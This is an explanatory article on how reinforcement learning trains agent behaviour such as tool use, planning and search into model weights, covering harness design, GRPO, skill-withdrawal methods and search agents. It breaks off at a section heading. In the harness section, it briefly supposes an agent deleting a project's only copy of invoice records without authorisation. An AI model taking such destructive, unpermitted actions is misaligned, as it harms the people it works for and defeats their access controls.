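# How reinforcement learning moves agent scaffolding into model weights

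## What the software around a language model does

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text that could follow it. An AI agent is a larger system built around such a model. Someone gives it a goal in ordinary language, and it works through many steps, such as reading files, running commands or searching the web, until it reaches the goal or stops. In 2022 and 2023, programmers supplied most of an agent's method by writing prompts and control programs that split a task into steps, and the model filled in the steps. Since 2024, developers have increasingly trained models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts whole tasks and an algorithm adjusts it based on the results. Much of the method now comes from the model itself. Training can move some of the surrounding software's functions into the model, but not all of them.

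### From a bare model to an agent

Suppose a shop's invoicing program has a small bug that makes it crash whenever someone exports an invoice dated 29 February. A user has reported the crash. The code is in a repository (a folder of source files with their history), along with a set of automatic tests.

A bare model can only turn the report into a reply, using its weights, the numbers fixed by training that determine how it responds to a given input. It has no memory between calls and no loop, according to the glossary in Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). The reply may contain a plausible repair, but the model has never seen the file it is repairing, and nobody has run the repaired code.

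An ordinary program can run the model in a loop, calling it, appending the reply to the text so far, and calling it again. On its own, the loop only produces more text, but it becomes useful once the model can call tools. The program lists the available tools in the model's input, and the model writes a request in an agreed format, for example to open `export.py`. The program recognises the format, opens the file and adds its contents to the text before the next call, so the model never accesses the file directly. With one tool that runs commands, the model can request a folder search, an edit or a test run, and receive the output.

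A working agent can need very little software around the model. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven agents, most of them built for programming. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, is roughly 100 lines of Python and has a single command-line tool, while Anthropic's Claude Code has 43 tools. Mini-SWE-agent's scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size, though the scores are self-reported and come from different models and dates.

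The next part is the prompt, the standing text that the program puts in front of the task. It describes the tools and usually gives advice, such as to reproduce the crash before changing anything and to leave the tests alone. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) point out in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that such guidance is only more text for the model to see, and that a mandatory check needs code outside the model's discretion.

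A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and twenty steps' worth of source files and test logs will take up much of it. Some software therefore manages memory by cutting or summarising the history, or by saving notes to a file for the next session. mini-SWE-agent lets the history grow. *What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) lists four things the software around a model needs to produce an agent: a loop, tools, active management of the context, and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. Applied strictly, the third condition would exclude mini-SWE-agent, which Barbaste and colleagues include. The concept has no sharp boundary, and exactly where it is drawn matters little.

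Finally, the software limits what the agent can do. A sandbox might confine the agent's commands to the project folder and block network access. Within the sandbox, permission rules determine which actions need a person's approval. The agent may run tests without asking, for example, but needs approval to send the change to the shop's live system. Gertler and colleagues distinguish sandboxes from permission rules because either can fail without the other. If an agent deletes the project's only copy of the invoice records without authorisation, that is a permission failure even though the sandbox is intact. Approval rules also can't contain a process that has already escaped the sandbox.

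### Three kinds of component

Engineers call this software the harness, which includes everything in a running agent except the weights. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), a harness determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, where state is stored, how the system recovers from failures, and when the system stops. Many sources use "scaffold" to mean the same thing, but Hugging Face reserves "scaffolding" for the prompt, tool descriptions, and context handling, and "harness" for the program that runs the loop.

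To work out what training can take over, it is more useful to divide the harness by whose work each part does. From here on, "scaffolding" means the part that plans, orders steps, stores information or checks work on the model's behalf. Execution components carry out the model's requests, and access controls allow or block them.

| Kind of component | What it does | In the bug example |
|---|---|---|
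| Scaffolding | Thinks for the model | Orders the steps, picks which files to show, summarises old test logs, insists on a test run |
| Execution | Carries out requests | Calls the model, opens `export.py`, writes the edit, runs the tests |
| Access control | Grants or refuses | Blocks the network, requires approval for the live system, stops the run at a spending limit |

A single piece of software often does more than one of these jobs. The same prompt can list the tools, which is execution, and contain an instruction to reproduce the crash first, which is scaffolding. A loop that passes requests back and forth is execution, and it is also scaffolding if it dictates their order.

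Gertler and colleagues have published the nearest scheme to this one. They sort eight components into bands for what an agent can do, what it is allowed to do, and what checks and sustains its behaviour. They put tools in the same band as planning, which suits their purpose of disclosure because both affect what the agent can accomplish. That grouping is less helpful here, because training can teach a model to plan, but the model still outputs only text and needs other software to open a file. Access control is a third case, because it depends on someone else setting the limits, and training them into the model would leave the model to impose them on itself.

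An affordance is something the system is equipped and permitted to do, such as run code, reach the internet or use a credential. It requires both an execution component that can perform the action and an access control that permits it. If the bug-fixing agent has a web tool but the sandbox blocks the network, it has no internet affordance. It also has none if the network is open but no tool can use it. Affordances therefore belong to the assembled system, so two agents with identical weights can have very different affordances.

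### The same bug, fixed twice

Suppose first that a programmer writes a pipeline with four fixed steps: locate, edit, test and submit. The program sends the model the bug report and a list of files, and prompts it to name the file that contains the bug. The model returns `export.py`. The program opens that file, sends its contents along with the report, and requests a corrected version. It then runs the tests without calling the model. If they pass, it submits the change; if they fail, it requests another edit, up to three times. If the first edit passes, the program calls the model twice, and the model doesn't control what happens between the calls.

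The weakness shows if the fault is in `dates.py`, which `export.py` merely uses. The pipeline will rewrite the wrong file three times and stop, because nobody wrote a step for going back to "locate". Still, pipelines of this sort have done respectably. Barbaste and colleagues cite Agentless, which localises, repairs and validates in a fixed sequence. Its developers report results competitive with free-running agents on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of real bug reports.

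In the second version, the model gets the bug report, a command line and a loop. It tries an export with the date that triggers the bug and finds `dates.py` in the error message. It opens that file, edits it and runs the tests, which show that the edit has broken something else. It revises the edit, runs the tests again and stops. The model chose the order of these steps, and the order would be different for another bug.

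Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pipelines*, a survey of agent research, give formal definitions of the two types of agent they see on either side of the shift. For the pipeline agent they write:

a = f_pipeline(π_θ)

Here θ (theta) stands for the model's weights. The letter π (pi) stands for a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next output given what the model has seen, so π_θ is the policy those particular weights embody. f_pipeline is the handcrafted logic around the model, which takes π_θ as a component, calls it when it likes and does what it likes with the answers. And a is the action that finally comes out, in this case the submitted repair. The model-native agent has a shorter formula:

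π_agent ≡ π_θ

π_agent is the policy of the agent as a whole, and the sign ≡ means that the two sides are one and the same thing. Nothing stands between the model's choice and the agent's. Training then adjusts π_θ(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s, so as to maximise some objective on the task. For the bug, s is everything now in the context window (the report, the opened files, the latest test output), a is the next command, and the objective might be that the tests pass.

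Sang and colleagues let f_pipeline be either a workflow program or a prompt, so the first formula covers some free loops as well as fixed sequences. If a model moves freely through a loop only because its prompt contains worked examples of how to do so, they still class it as a pipeline agent. An agent fits the second formula only if its method comes from θ, though someone watching it run might see no difference between it and the prompted agent.

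The second formula also claims too much if taken literally. Hugging Face's glossary distinguishes a policy from an agent because the same weights behave very differently with other prompts, tools and memory. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) goes further, arguing that agency emerges from the coupling between the model and its surroundings, not from the model alone. The formula leaves out the program that opens `dates.py`. But Sang and colleagues describe capabilities as "progressively internalized", and they expect a system layer to remain, with its role shifting from compensating for the model's deficits to supporting the model. The formula is more accurate as a limiting case, and as a description of what chooses the next step rather than what carries it out.

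### The first agents, 2022 to 2023

In *ReAct* (October 2022), Yao, Zhao and colleagues gave the free loop its standard form by prompting a model to alternate between writing a thought, taking an action and reading the resulting observation. They did not change the weights of their main model, Google's PaLM-540B. For one question-answering benchmark, the prompt contained six hand-written examples, and the model could search Wikipedia, look up a string on a page, or finish. On a text-based household game and a simulated shopping site, the model needed only one or two examples to beat systems trained on thousands of tasks, by 34 and 10 percentage points respectively.

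*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traces the gains on the household game to the close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the test tasks, not to the interleaving of thought and action. Even swapping in synonyms affected the results. Yao and colleagues had themselves found a hint that fine-tuning would work better. With the smaller PaLM models, ReAct prompting did worst of the four methods they compared, but ReAct did best after they fine-tuned those models on 3,000 successful runs.

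Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, put one of these decisions into the weights outright. They had a model of 6.7 billion parameters insert possible tool calls into ordinary text, ran the calls, and kept only those that helped it predict the words that followed. The test was

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ_f

where L⁺ is the model's prediction error on the following text when it sees the call and its result, L⁻ is the error without the result (with or without the bare call, whichever is lower), and τ_f is a threshold. Then they trained the model on the text with the surviving calls in place. It learned when to reach for a calculator or a question-answering system, and on a set of factual completions it beat GPT-3, a model some 25 times its size. Outside software still had to interrupt the model in mid-sentence, run the call and insert the answer. The trained model could not chain tools,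 feeding one result into the next, and it could not browse through search results, so fixing even the invoice bug was well beyond it.

AutoGPT went the other way, with a great deal of autonomy and no training. Toran Bruce Richards released it on 30 March 2023, according to IBM's *What is AutoGPT?*, and the project page of Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, his company's program, promised to chain together GPT-4's "thoughts" to achieve "whatever goal you set". BabyAGI, a similar program, appeared the same spring. McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, a practitioner's essay, calls the pair "premature autonomy" and explains their failure with a line of arithmetic. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and a task takes 20 steps, the chance of getting every step right is

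0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

or about 36%. The fixed pipeline for the invoice bug needs two correct answers from the model, and 0.95² is about 90%. This goes a long way towards explaining why sensible engineers in 2023 preferred pipelines, and why, on McAteer's account, coding products such as Cursor and Copilot left a person in charge of the loop. A later measurement points the same way, though it compares a specialised harness with a general one: Gertler and colleagues report that GPT-4o solved 21.5% of the hard tasks on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, in a harness made for the purpose, and 6.7% under AutoGPT.

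The 36% figure is an illustration that assumes errors are independent and never repaired. If errors cluster in a few hard tasks, more than 36% of runs will be error-free. The second assumption, under which a single error makes the whole run fail, matters far more. It was a fair approximation for the early agents. Yao and colleagues examined a sample of ReAct's failed runs by hand and attributed 47% to reasoning errors, a category that includes runs in which the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. They attributed another 23% to searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model struggled to recover.

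A model that has learned to recover from errors doesn't fail a task every time it makes one. If it errs on 5% of steps but notices and repairs four out of five errors, its effective reliability is 99% per step, and its chance of completing a 20-step task is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Bug fixing suits this kind of recovery because a failed test reveals the error and an edit is easy to undo. Agent-R, one of the training methods that Sang and colleagues survey, turns a model's failed attempts into examples of failure followed by correction and trains the model on them, which doesn't require changing the loop around the model.

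## How training on whole tasks changes the weights

In agentic reinforcement learning, a developer supplies tasks, a harness in which the model can attempt them, and a way of scoring the results. Nobody has to write down how to do the tasks. Sang and colleagues see this as the main advantage over training on examples, because it is too expensive to have people write out every step of a task such as producing a research report.

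### One training step

Suppose the invoice bug is one of the training tasks, and a training program has the model attempt it eight times. Each complete attempt, with the model's outputs and the tool results in order, is a rollout. All eight start from the same bug report and a fresh copy of the repository, but the program draws each output at random from the policy's probabilities, so the rollouts soon diverge. In one, the model goes straight to `export.py`, while in another it reproduces the crash first. The harness executes the tool calls and adds the results to the context, as it would in ordinary use. When the model submits a repair or runs out of steps, a checker runs the tests and assigns a reward r of 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't.

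The program then compares the rollouts with one another. Most of the work described below uses or adapts Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It gives rollout i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the eight rewards. If two rollouts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second large network to estimate how well an attempt ought to go. GRPO avoids that expense by using the group's own average.

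The last part of the step changes the weights. In its simplest form, the objective is

J(θ) = (1/n) Σ_i A_i Σ_t log π_θ(y_{i,t} | c_{i,t})

Here n is the number of rollouts, y_{i,t} is the t-th token (a word or part of one) that the model wrote in rollout i, and c_{i,t} is everything in the context window when the model wrote that token. The program changes θ slightly in the direction that increases J. This makes every token the model wrote in rollout i more probable in its context if A_i is positive, and less probable if A_i is negative.

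Practical versions of the algorithm limit how much one training step can change the model. They replace the log-probability with the ratio between a token's new probability and its probability when the model generated it, and they stop rewarding changes that push this ratio outside a range around 1. *SkillScaffold* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets the range at 0.80 to 1.28. GRPO also divides each rollout's sum by the rollout's length, and many developers add a penalty for drifting from a fixed reference model.

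The sum over t covers only tokens that the model wrote. A rollout also contains file contents, error messages and test logs, and the program masks these, which means that they stay in the context but contribute nothing to the loss. The reason is visible in the probability of a whole rollout:

P(rollout) = Π_t π_θ(a_t | s_t) · P_env(o_t | s_t, a_t)

The first factor is the model's choice of action. The second is the probability that the environment returns output o_t, which drops out of the gradient because it doesn't contain θ. The mask also has a practical purpose. Without it, a successful rollout would train the model to write test logs, when it should learn to request a test run and wait for the log. For this reason, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) masked the retrieved passages when they trained the search agent in *Search-R1*, and they found that masking made training more stable.

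### Which actions get the credit

The checker issues one number for the whole rollout, so the objective treats a brilliant diagnosis and a pointless detour in the same rollout alike. What separates them is how often each appears in the other rollouts. Ignoring differences in length, the net push on a behaviour is the sum of the advantages of the rollouts that contain it. For the eight attempts at the invoice bug, it might look like this:

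| Behaviour | In the 2 successes | In the 6 failures | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the tests before submitting | 2 | 1 | +2.89 |
| Opens the README | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Renames a variable for no reason | 1 | 1 | +1.15 |
| Edits only `export.py` | 0 | 5 | −2.89 |

Training reinforces the habit of running the tests, but it also reinforces the renaming, which did nothing. Over thousands of groups, such accidents should roughly cancel, while a useful habit keeps appearing in successful rollouts. This takes many rollouts, and longer tasks need more. If a model finds the fault at step 5 and ruins the repair at step 90, the update penalises both steps.

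One remedy is to compare individual steps. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SIRI*, build on an algorithm called GiGPO, which looks for states that several rollouts of the same task passed through and compares the actions they took from there. It then adds a step-level advantage to the usual one:

A = A_episode + ω · A_step

where ω sets the balance. In their comparison, with a model of 7 billion parameters, GiGPO solved 90.8% of tasks in ALFWorld (the text-based household game on which Yao and colleagues had tested ReAct), against 77.6% for GRPO. Zhong and colleagues found the reverse with a different 8-billion-parameter model, 76.7% for GiGPO and 85.6% for GRPO, although GiGPO did better in their runs on WebShop, the simulated shopping site. Step-level credit is evidently no sure gain. It also needs states that recur, which a household game with a few rooms provides more readily than a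 code repository.

A worse problem arises when all eight rollouts get the same reward, because every advantage is then zero and the model learns nothing from them. More generally, if a fraction p of n rollouts succeeds, the sizes of the advantages add up to 2n√(p(1 − p)), which peaks when half succeed. If each rollout has a probability q of succeeding, the chance that a group of eight contains both a success and a failure is 1 − q⁸ − (1 − q)⁸, or about 99% at q = 0.5 but only 8% at q = 0.01. A model that almost always fails a task will therefore learn almost nothing from attempting it. Zhong and colleagues dropped such tasks, and those the model always solved, from the training set for one of their benchmarks.

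A model is unlikely to learn hard tasks that are dropped from its training, so researchers bring scaffolding back as a training aid. A few lines of advice in the prompt can help the model succeed in some rollouts of a task it would otherwise almost always fail. With too much advice, nearly all the rollouts succeed, and they again differ little. *PATS* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes advice that maximises immediate success from advice that produces groups of rollouts the model can learn more from. An earlier version of the paper, by Shi and colleagues, gives an example from ALFWorld, in which the model succeeded in seven of eight rollouts with a fixed library of advice and in four of eight with sparser advice drawn from its own recent attempts. By the formula above, the second group carries about 50% more learning signal than the first.

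### What the harness supplies during training

The context c in the objective includes whatever the harness puts there. Training raises the probability of good actions given that context. If every training context contains a certain piece of scaffolding, the objective doesn't reward the model for doing well without it.

If the harness lets the model decide whether to run tests while fixing the invoice bug, some rollouts will run them and others won't, and training can reinforce the better choice. If the harness runs the tests automatically before each submission, the model never writes the request to run them, so there are no tokens to reinforce. If the prompt always includes an instruction to run the tests, the model may just get better at following that instruction. It would take an experiment to find out whether the model still runs the tests when the instruction is removed.

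SkillRL (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps a growing library of "skills", short pieces of written advice, and puts the relevant ones in the prompt both during and after training. Shi and colleagues trained models this way and then tested them without the library. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate on ALFWorld fell from 71.9% to 47.4%, some 20 points below the same model trained by plain GRPO without skills (67.9%). A 7-billion-parameter model fell only from 91.4% to 84.8%, still well above GRPO's 71.7%. Zhong and colleagues ran the same check on another skill-based method, Evolving-RL. Without skills, its success rate fell from 41.8% to 27.7% on WebShop but rose slightly on ALFWorld, from 74.8% to 77.0%.

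So a model can come to depend on permanent support, though this doesn't always happen. The small SkillRL model is the clearest example of the risk, since it did worse after training with the library than after training without it.

### Withdrawing the support

An obvious way to get a model to absorb its scaffolding is to remove the scaffolding during training, while the model can still learn to work without it. In *SKILL0*, Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026) do this in stages. Their ALFWorld training has three, with at most six, three and then zero skill files in the prompt. Every ten steps they measure the model's accuracy on matching tasks with and without each file, discard the files that don't help, and keep the most helpful ones within the limit. A file's measured benefit rises as the model learns to use it, then falls back towards zero.

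The result depended on both the timetable and the order in which files were removed. When Lu and colleagues kept the limit at six files throughout, removing the skills afterwards lowered the model's score by 13.3 points, whereas under the timetable removal raised it by 1.6. When they chose at random which files to drop at each stage, removal lowered the score by 13.7 points.

PATS adjusts its advice according to the model's competence rather than on a fixed schedule. Training starts with no advice. After each step, a program identifies what the successful rollouts in the groups did that the failed ones did not, and a separate, frozen model proposes edits to the advice. A running average of the success rate on each type of task determines which edits the program accepts. The program allows additions at low rates, mainly revisions at middle rates, and only changes that don't lengthen the advice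 at high rates. The new advice applies from the next step on, and the finished model runs without advice.

He and colleagues take a more direct route in SIRI. The model first trains without skills, then summarises its own successful rollouts into skills and tests them by attempting tasks both with and without. In the final phase, the program takes actions that the model chose with skills in the prompt and trains it to choose them without, by minimising

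L = −Σ w · log π_θ(a⁺ | context without skills)

where a⁺ is an action from a skill-assisted rollout. The weight w is zero unless the skills raised the average reward on that task and the action itself had a positive advantage. This attacks the crutch problem at its source, because the context in the formula is the one the model will face in use.

These are the main results, as percentages of tasks solved. "Ordinary RL" is each paper's own baseline, trained without skills.

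| Method and setting | Ordinary RL | With support | Support removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKILL0, 3B model, ALFWorld | 78.2 | 86.3 | 87.9 |
| PATS, 1.5B, ALFWorld | 67.9 | 79.1 | 80.7 |
| PATS, 7B, ALFWorld | 71.7 | 90.0 | 89.3 |
| PATS, 7B, WebShop | 57.6 | 78.2 | 78.4 |
| SIRI before the final phase, 7B, WebShop | 72.8 | 80.5 | 71.9 |
| SIRI after the final phase, 7B, WebShop | 72.8 | – | 81.3 |

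The SIRI rows come closest to isolating absorption. Before the final phase, the model did well with skills but no better than the baseline without them, so practice with skills had left nothing measurable in the weights. After that phase, the model did as well without skills as it had with them. These are single figures, however, and results vary a good deal between training runs. Shi and colleagues found a standard deviation of 10 points over three runs of plain GRPO on WebShop with a model of the same size.

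PATS has the better statistics, with three runs for each setting, and its ablations show how much the scaffold contributed. Of the 12.9 points that the 1.5B model gained over GRPO on ALFWorld, 7.1 came from the scaffold and the rest from a preliminary round of supervised training that teaches the model to read the advice. Without that round, the result fell to 47.9%. A version that could add and delete advice but not revise it reached 68.1%, which is worse than the 73.6% reached with no scaffold after the same preliminary round, so badly managed support can do harm even if the developer eventually removes it.

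Shi and colleagues also tried to measure the transfer during training, in a smaller experiment with a fixed set of skills. They took 24 successful rollouts that the initial model had produced with skills and measured the probability that the model in training assigned to them, with and without the skills in the prompt. The gap between these probabilities shrank by 38% over 50 training steps. The trained model then solved 23.0% of test tasks without skills and 34.4% with them in the prompt. A model trained without skills solved 17.7%. By these figures, about a third of the benefit had moved into the weights, but this estimate is very rough because the spreads are 6 to 8 points and the test covered only two game files.

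Other methods use both assisted and unassisted attempts throughout training. In *SKILLC*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) pair the two on the same task and adjust the advantages to favour success without skills. They report gains of 5.5 points on ALFWorld and 4.4 on WebShop over the strongest earlier method of this type. In SkillScaffold, by Zhong and colleagues, the model makes four attempts alone, writes candidate skills from the results, and makes four more attempts with the best candidate, or with none if none looks likely to help. The researchers took training tasks on which skills had helped early on and later retested the model on them without skills. Success rose by 29.6 points on ALFWorld and 65.0 on ScienceWorld, a simulator of school science experiments. Some of that rise would have come from more training on the same tasks. A fairer comparison is with their ablation, in which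 the model learned to write skills but never acted on them. It scored 90.3% on ALFWorld, against 94.8% for the full method.

Results from one laboratory don't always replicate in another. Lu and colleagues report that SKILL0 scored 89.8% on ALFWorld with a 7B model. Shi and colleagues reran it on a text-only model of the same size and got 78.1%. With a 1.5B model they got 57.6%, ten points below plain GRPO. The change of model may explain the lower scores, or SKILL0's fixed timetable may withdraw help too early for a weak model.

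### Imitating scaffolded runs

The older way to get an agent's behaviour into the weights is to record successful runs by a capable, well-equipped agent (the teacher) and train a second model to reproduce them. Engineers call this distillation, or supervised fine-tuning. The loss is −Σ log π_θ(y_t | c_t), summed over the tokens the teacher wrote. This is the simple reinforcement learning objective with every advantage set to 1 and with rollouts from the teacher instead of the model being trained.

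Rollouts borrowed from a teacher let the student learn from successes on tasks it could never have solved itself. But they contain no failures for the student to learn to avoid, and they show how the teacher acts in situations the teacher reached, while the student will need to recover from its own mistakes.

Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues ran more than 100 controlled experiments on this route for *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (2026). They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 100,000 recorded examples of a teacher model working in a fixed harness. It averaged 44.8% on seven agent benchmarks, 3.9 points above the best earlier model with open training data. Of the teachers, GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, but students of the weaker GLM-4.7 scored about 5 points higher on it than students of GPT-5.3-Codex. Discarding runs of fewer than five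 turns also improved results, even when the amount of training text was kept equal. The experiments don't establish why, but one plausible reason is that long runs show more checking and recovery, which a very strong teacher needs less.

Imitation and reinforcement learning work well together. For an 8B model, Raoof and colleagues got a better average from imitation followed by reinforcement learning than from their best single-stage training. PATS also depends on its supervised warm-up, and in SIRI's last phase the model without skills is trained to imitate the model with skills. It is harder to know how the leading developers combine the two methods. Raoof and colleagues point out that the DeepSeek-V4 paper is more than 50 pages long but describes the training data in two paragraphs.

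### Search, amplification and distillation

Before there were language-model agents, researchers were already using extra machinery to improve a model's decisions, then training the model to make the improved decisions unaided. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) named this cycle expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and applied it to the board game Hex. A neural network proposes moves, a tree search uses those proposals to look ahead and find better ones, and the network trains on what the search found. The improved network then proposes better moves, which improves the next search.

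AlphaGo Zero made the method famous. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) started with a network that played at random. They trained its move probabilities to match those of the search, and its evaluation of each position to match the game's eventual winner. The search has the same role as the skills in SIRI. The network never absorbed all of the search's benefit. The full system reached an Elo rating of 5,185, while the network reached 3,055 without search. At that gap, the weaker player would almost never win. As the network learned to match the search, the search also became stronger because it used the improved network.

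In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed a version for questions whose answers nobody can check directly. A person splits a hard question into parts, gives them to several copies of a model, and combines the replies. The person and the copies together form the "amplified" model. The original model trains to give the combined answer by itself, and the next round uses copies of the improved model. The experiments covered five small algorithmic problems, with a program in place of the person.

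In the terms of iterated amplification, a multi-step harness is an amplifier, and training on its successful runs is the distillation step. The agent methods above need a check of whether the outcome was right to provide their training signal, whereas Christiano and colleagues designed iterated amplification to work without one.

### New ability or better reliability

Suppose training lifts a model's success rate on some task from 1% to 80%. It may have acquired an ability, or it may have had the ability and learned to use it dependably. Researchers try to separate the two with a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For independent attempts with success rate p, it is

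pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 0.01 and k = 256, this probability is about 92%. A model that looks incapable on one attempt may almost always solve the task at least once given enough attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the measure in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* to mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained by reinforcement learning scored higher at k = 1, but the untrained versions overtook them as k grew. This suggests that training concentrated probability on solutions the model could already reach, and lost a few others. Distillation from a stronger model did extend what the student could solve.

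Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL*. They trained a 1.5B model for over 2,000 steps on a broad mixture of problems. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded every time, while the original model failed no matter how many times they sampled it. Both results can be right. Training has little to add where the original model is already strong, as on standard mathematics, and ProRL's clearest gains came on less familiar problems after long training.

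AlphaGo Zero started with no ability to play Go, which shows that reinforcement learning can in principle create an ability from nothing. It could learn even from random play because every game of Go has a winner. A model producing random text would never fix an invoice bug, so it would have no success to learn from. Reinforcement learning on agent tasks therefore has to start with tasks the model can already complete at least occasionally.

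The agent experiments of 2026 mostly fit the reliability reading. In He and colleagues' tests, an untrained 7B model solved none of ALFWorld's heating tasks when asked directly. The same model solved 13% with ReAct prompting, so the initial zero was a poor guide to what its weights contained. After SIRI training, it solved 86%. When a stronger model, Gemini-3-Flash, wrote the skills, training went faster at first but the final results were comparable. This suggests that those skills held little that the smaller model couldn't extract from its own successes.

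Zhong and colleagues report inconclusive evidence for the other side. On tasks where the model had failed all four of its unaided attempts, it succeeded in 21.1% of fresh attempts, nearly always with a skill in the prompt. But a model with a true success rate of 20% will fail four times in a row 41% of the time, so the model could probably already solve many of these tasks occasionally. None of these agent results includes the hundreds of unaided samples per task needed to settle the dispute.

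This distinction matters less for long tasks than it does in mathematics. In the earlier example of a 20-step task, learning to repair errors raised the chance of success from about 36% to 82%, though the model could already do every step. Someone who tried each version once might well conclude that only the version that repairs errors could do the task, and on a live system there may be no second attempt.

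## Tool use and planning as trained behaviour

Engineers built pipelines for web research and software repair before anyone trained a model to do either from start to finish, so both tasks allow a comparison between hand-built and trained systems. Both tasks also suit reinforcement learning, because a program can check a short factual answer or run a test suite and turn the result into a reward.

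### Web research

Early AI search products such as Perplexity worked in fixed stages. A program expanded the question into search queries, retrieved pages, and had a model write an answer from them. Google's first Deep Research agent searched in several rounds, but, according to Sang and colleagues, an engineered pipeline still managed the rounds and the final report.

OpenAI built deep research (2025) on o3, a model it had trained to decide when and how to call tools while reasoning. It then fine-tuned o3 further so that the model itself would plan the whole investigation. Sang and colleagues credit this with greater consistency over long tasks and deeper searching. But comparing products can't isolate the effect of training, because the products also differ in their starting models, tools and harnesses.

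Jin and colleagues held the starting model fixed in their experiments on the search agent Search-R1. They gave Qwen2.5 models of three sizes one tool, a search engine that returned three passages per query from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Each rollout could contain at most 4,096 tokens and four actions, including the final answer. The reward was 1 if the answer exactly matched the reference and 0 otherwise. They trained each model on questions from two datasets and tested it on those two and five others.

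The table gives the average percentage of exact matches. Every row uses the instruction-tuned version of the model, and the first column of results shows the better result from two prompting methods.

| Model size | Free search, prompted only | Fixed retrieval | RL without search | RL with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 25.5 | 27.0 | 22.4 | 32.5 |
| 7B | 23.9 | 30.4 | 27.1 | 38.5 |
| 14B | 31.0 | 28.1 | 33.9 | 43.3 |

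Without training, the two smaller models did worse when they chose their own searches than when a program retrieved passages for the question and put them in the prompt. After training, choosing their own searches gave better results at every size, by 15.2 points for the largest model. The models trained without a search engine are a useful control because they also practised reasoning and giving the short answers that exact-match scoring rewards. The models trained with search scored roughly 10 points higher than these.

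The gain extended to the five datasets absent from training, where the 7B model averaged 38.7%, against 29.6% for fixed retrieval. Nearly all of the difference came from three datasets whose questions require facts from several pages, where a good second query depends on what the first one found. On the other two, which have simpler questions, the trained model was ahead by only 2.5 and 0.5 points.

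The number of passages the execution software returned per search also affected what the model learned. In runs that started from the 7B base model, the average was 37.5% with one passage, 43.1% with three and 40.0% with five. Jin and colleagues suspect that the sets of five contained more irrelevant text, which may have made the model less likely to use what it retrieved.

### Search habits that nobody scripted

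The prompt in Search-R1 specified how the model should mark its reasoning, queries and answer, and allowed any number of searches. It included no instructions for splitting up a question or responding to a poor result, but the trained model did both. Asked what profession Chris Jericho and Gary Barlow have in common, it searched for the two names together, found information only about Jericho, and then searched for Barlow separately.

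Another question asked for the birthplace of the singer behind a perfume named Curious. The model trained without search guessed Beyoncé and answered Houston. The model trained with search looked up the perfume, found Britney Spears, looked up her birthplace, then searched for the town before answering. Jin and colleagues call the last search self-verification, and it may have been. But the reward did not penalize extra searches, and the three searches and the answer used all four allowed actions, so a habit of searching until only one action remained would have produced the same behaviour.

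The better evidence that training produced the searching is that the number of valid searches per rollout rose during training, along with the reward. The model had no examples to imitate. *ReSearch* (2025) also trained models to search without examples, using only a reward for the outcome. However, the count doesn't distinguish searches prompted by a failed search from other searches, so the evidence for re-querying after a poor result is still a handful of transcripts.

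*Kimi-Researcher* (2025), from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, applies the same approach to the open web. The company started from an internal version of its Kimi model and gave it a search tool, a text browser and a tool for running code. The finished agent averages 23 steps per task, and software that discarded old documents let rollouts run past 50. To teach the model when to use a tool, the company built tasks that are infeasible or very slow without one.

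The reward depended on the final answer, with a discount for long solutions. In a successful rollout of T steps, step i earned

reward_i = r · γ^(T − i)

where r is the reward for the outcome and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. If γ were 0.95 and r were 1, the first step of a 10-step success would earn 0.63, and the first step of a 30-step success only 0.23. This favours opening moves that lead quickly to an answer, and it makes aimless extra searching less attractive than it was in Search-R1.

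Moonshot AI reports that its model's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, rose from 8.6% to 26.9% "almost entirely" through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3-mini graded the answers. The result lacks controls like those in Search-R1, so some of the 18.3-point gain may come from access to the tools rather than from training. Moonshot AI also reports emergent abilities, and Geeky Gadgets, a technology news site, describes the agent revising hypotheses when sources conflict and checking information before it answers. These reports are anecdotal because they don't count how often the agent did this before and after training.

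All of these projects trained on questions with known answers. A literature review or market analysis has no such answer, and readers judge it partly on insight, which Sang and colleagues consider hard to turn into a reward. They also warn that rewarding outcomes on the noisy open web may reinforce answers that are right by chance over well-supported ones.

### Software repair before training

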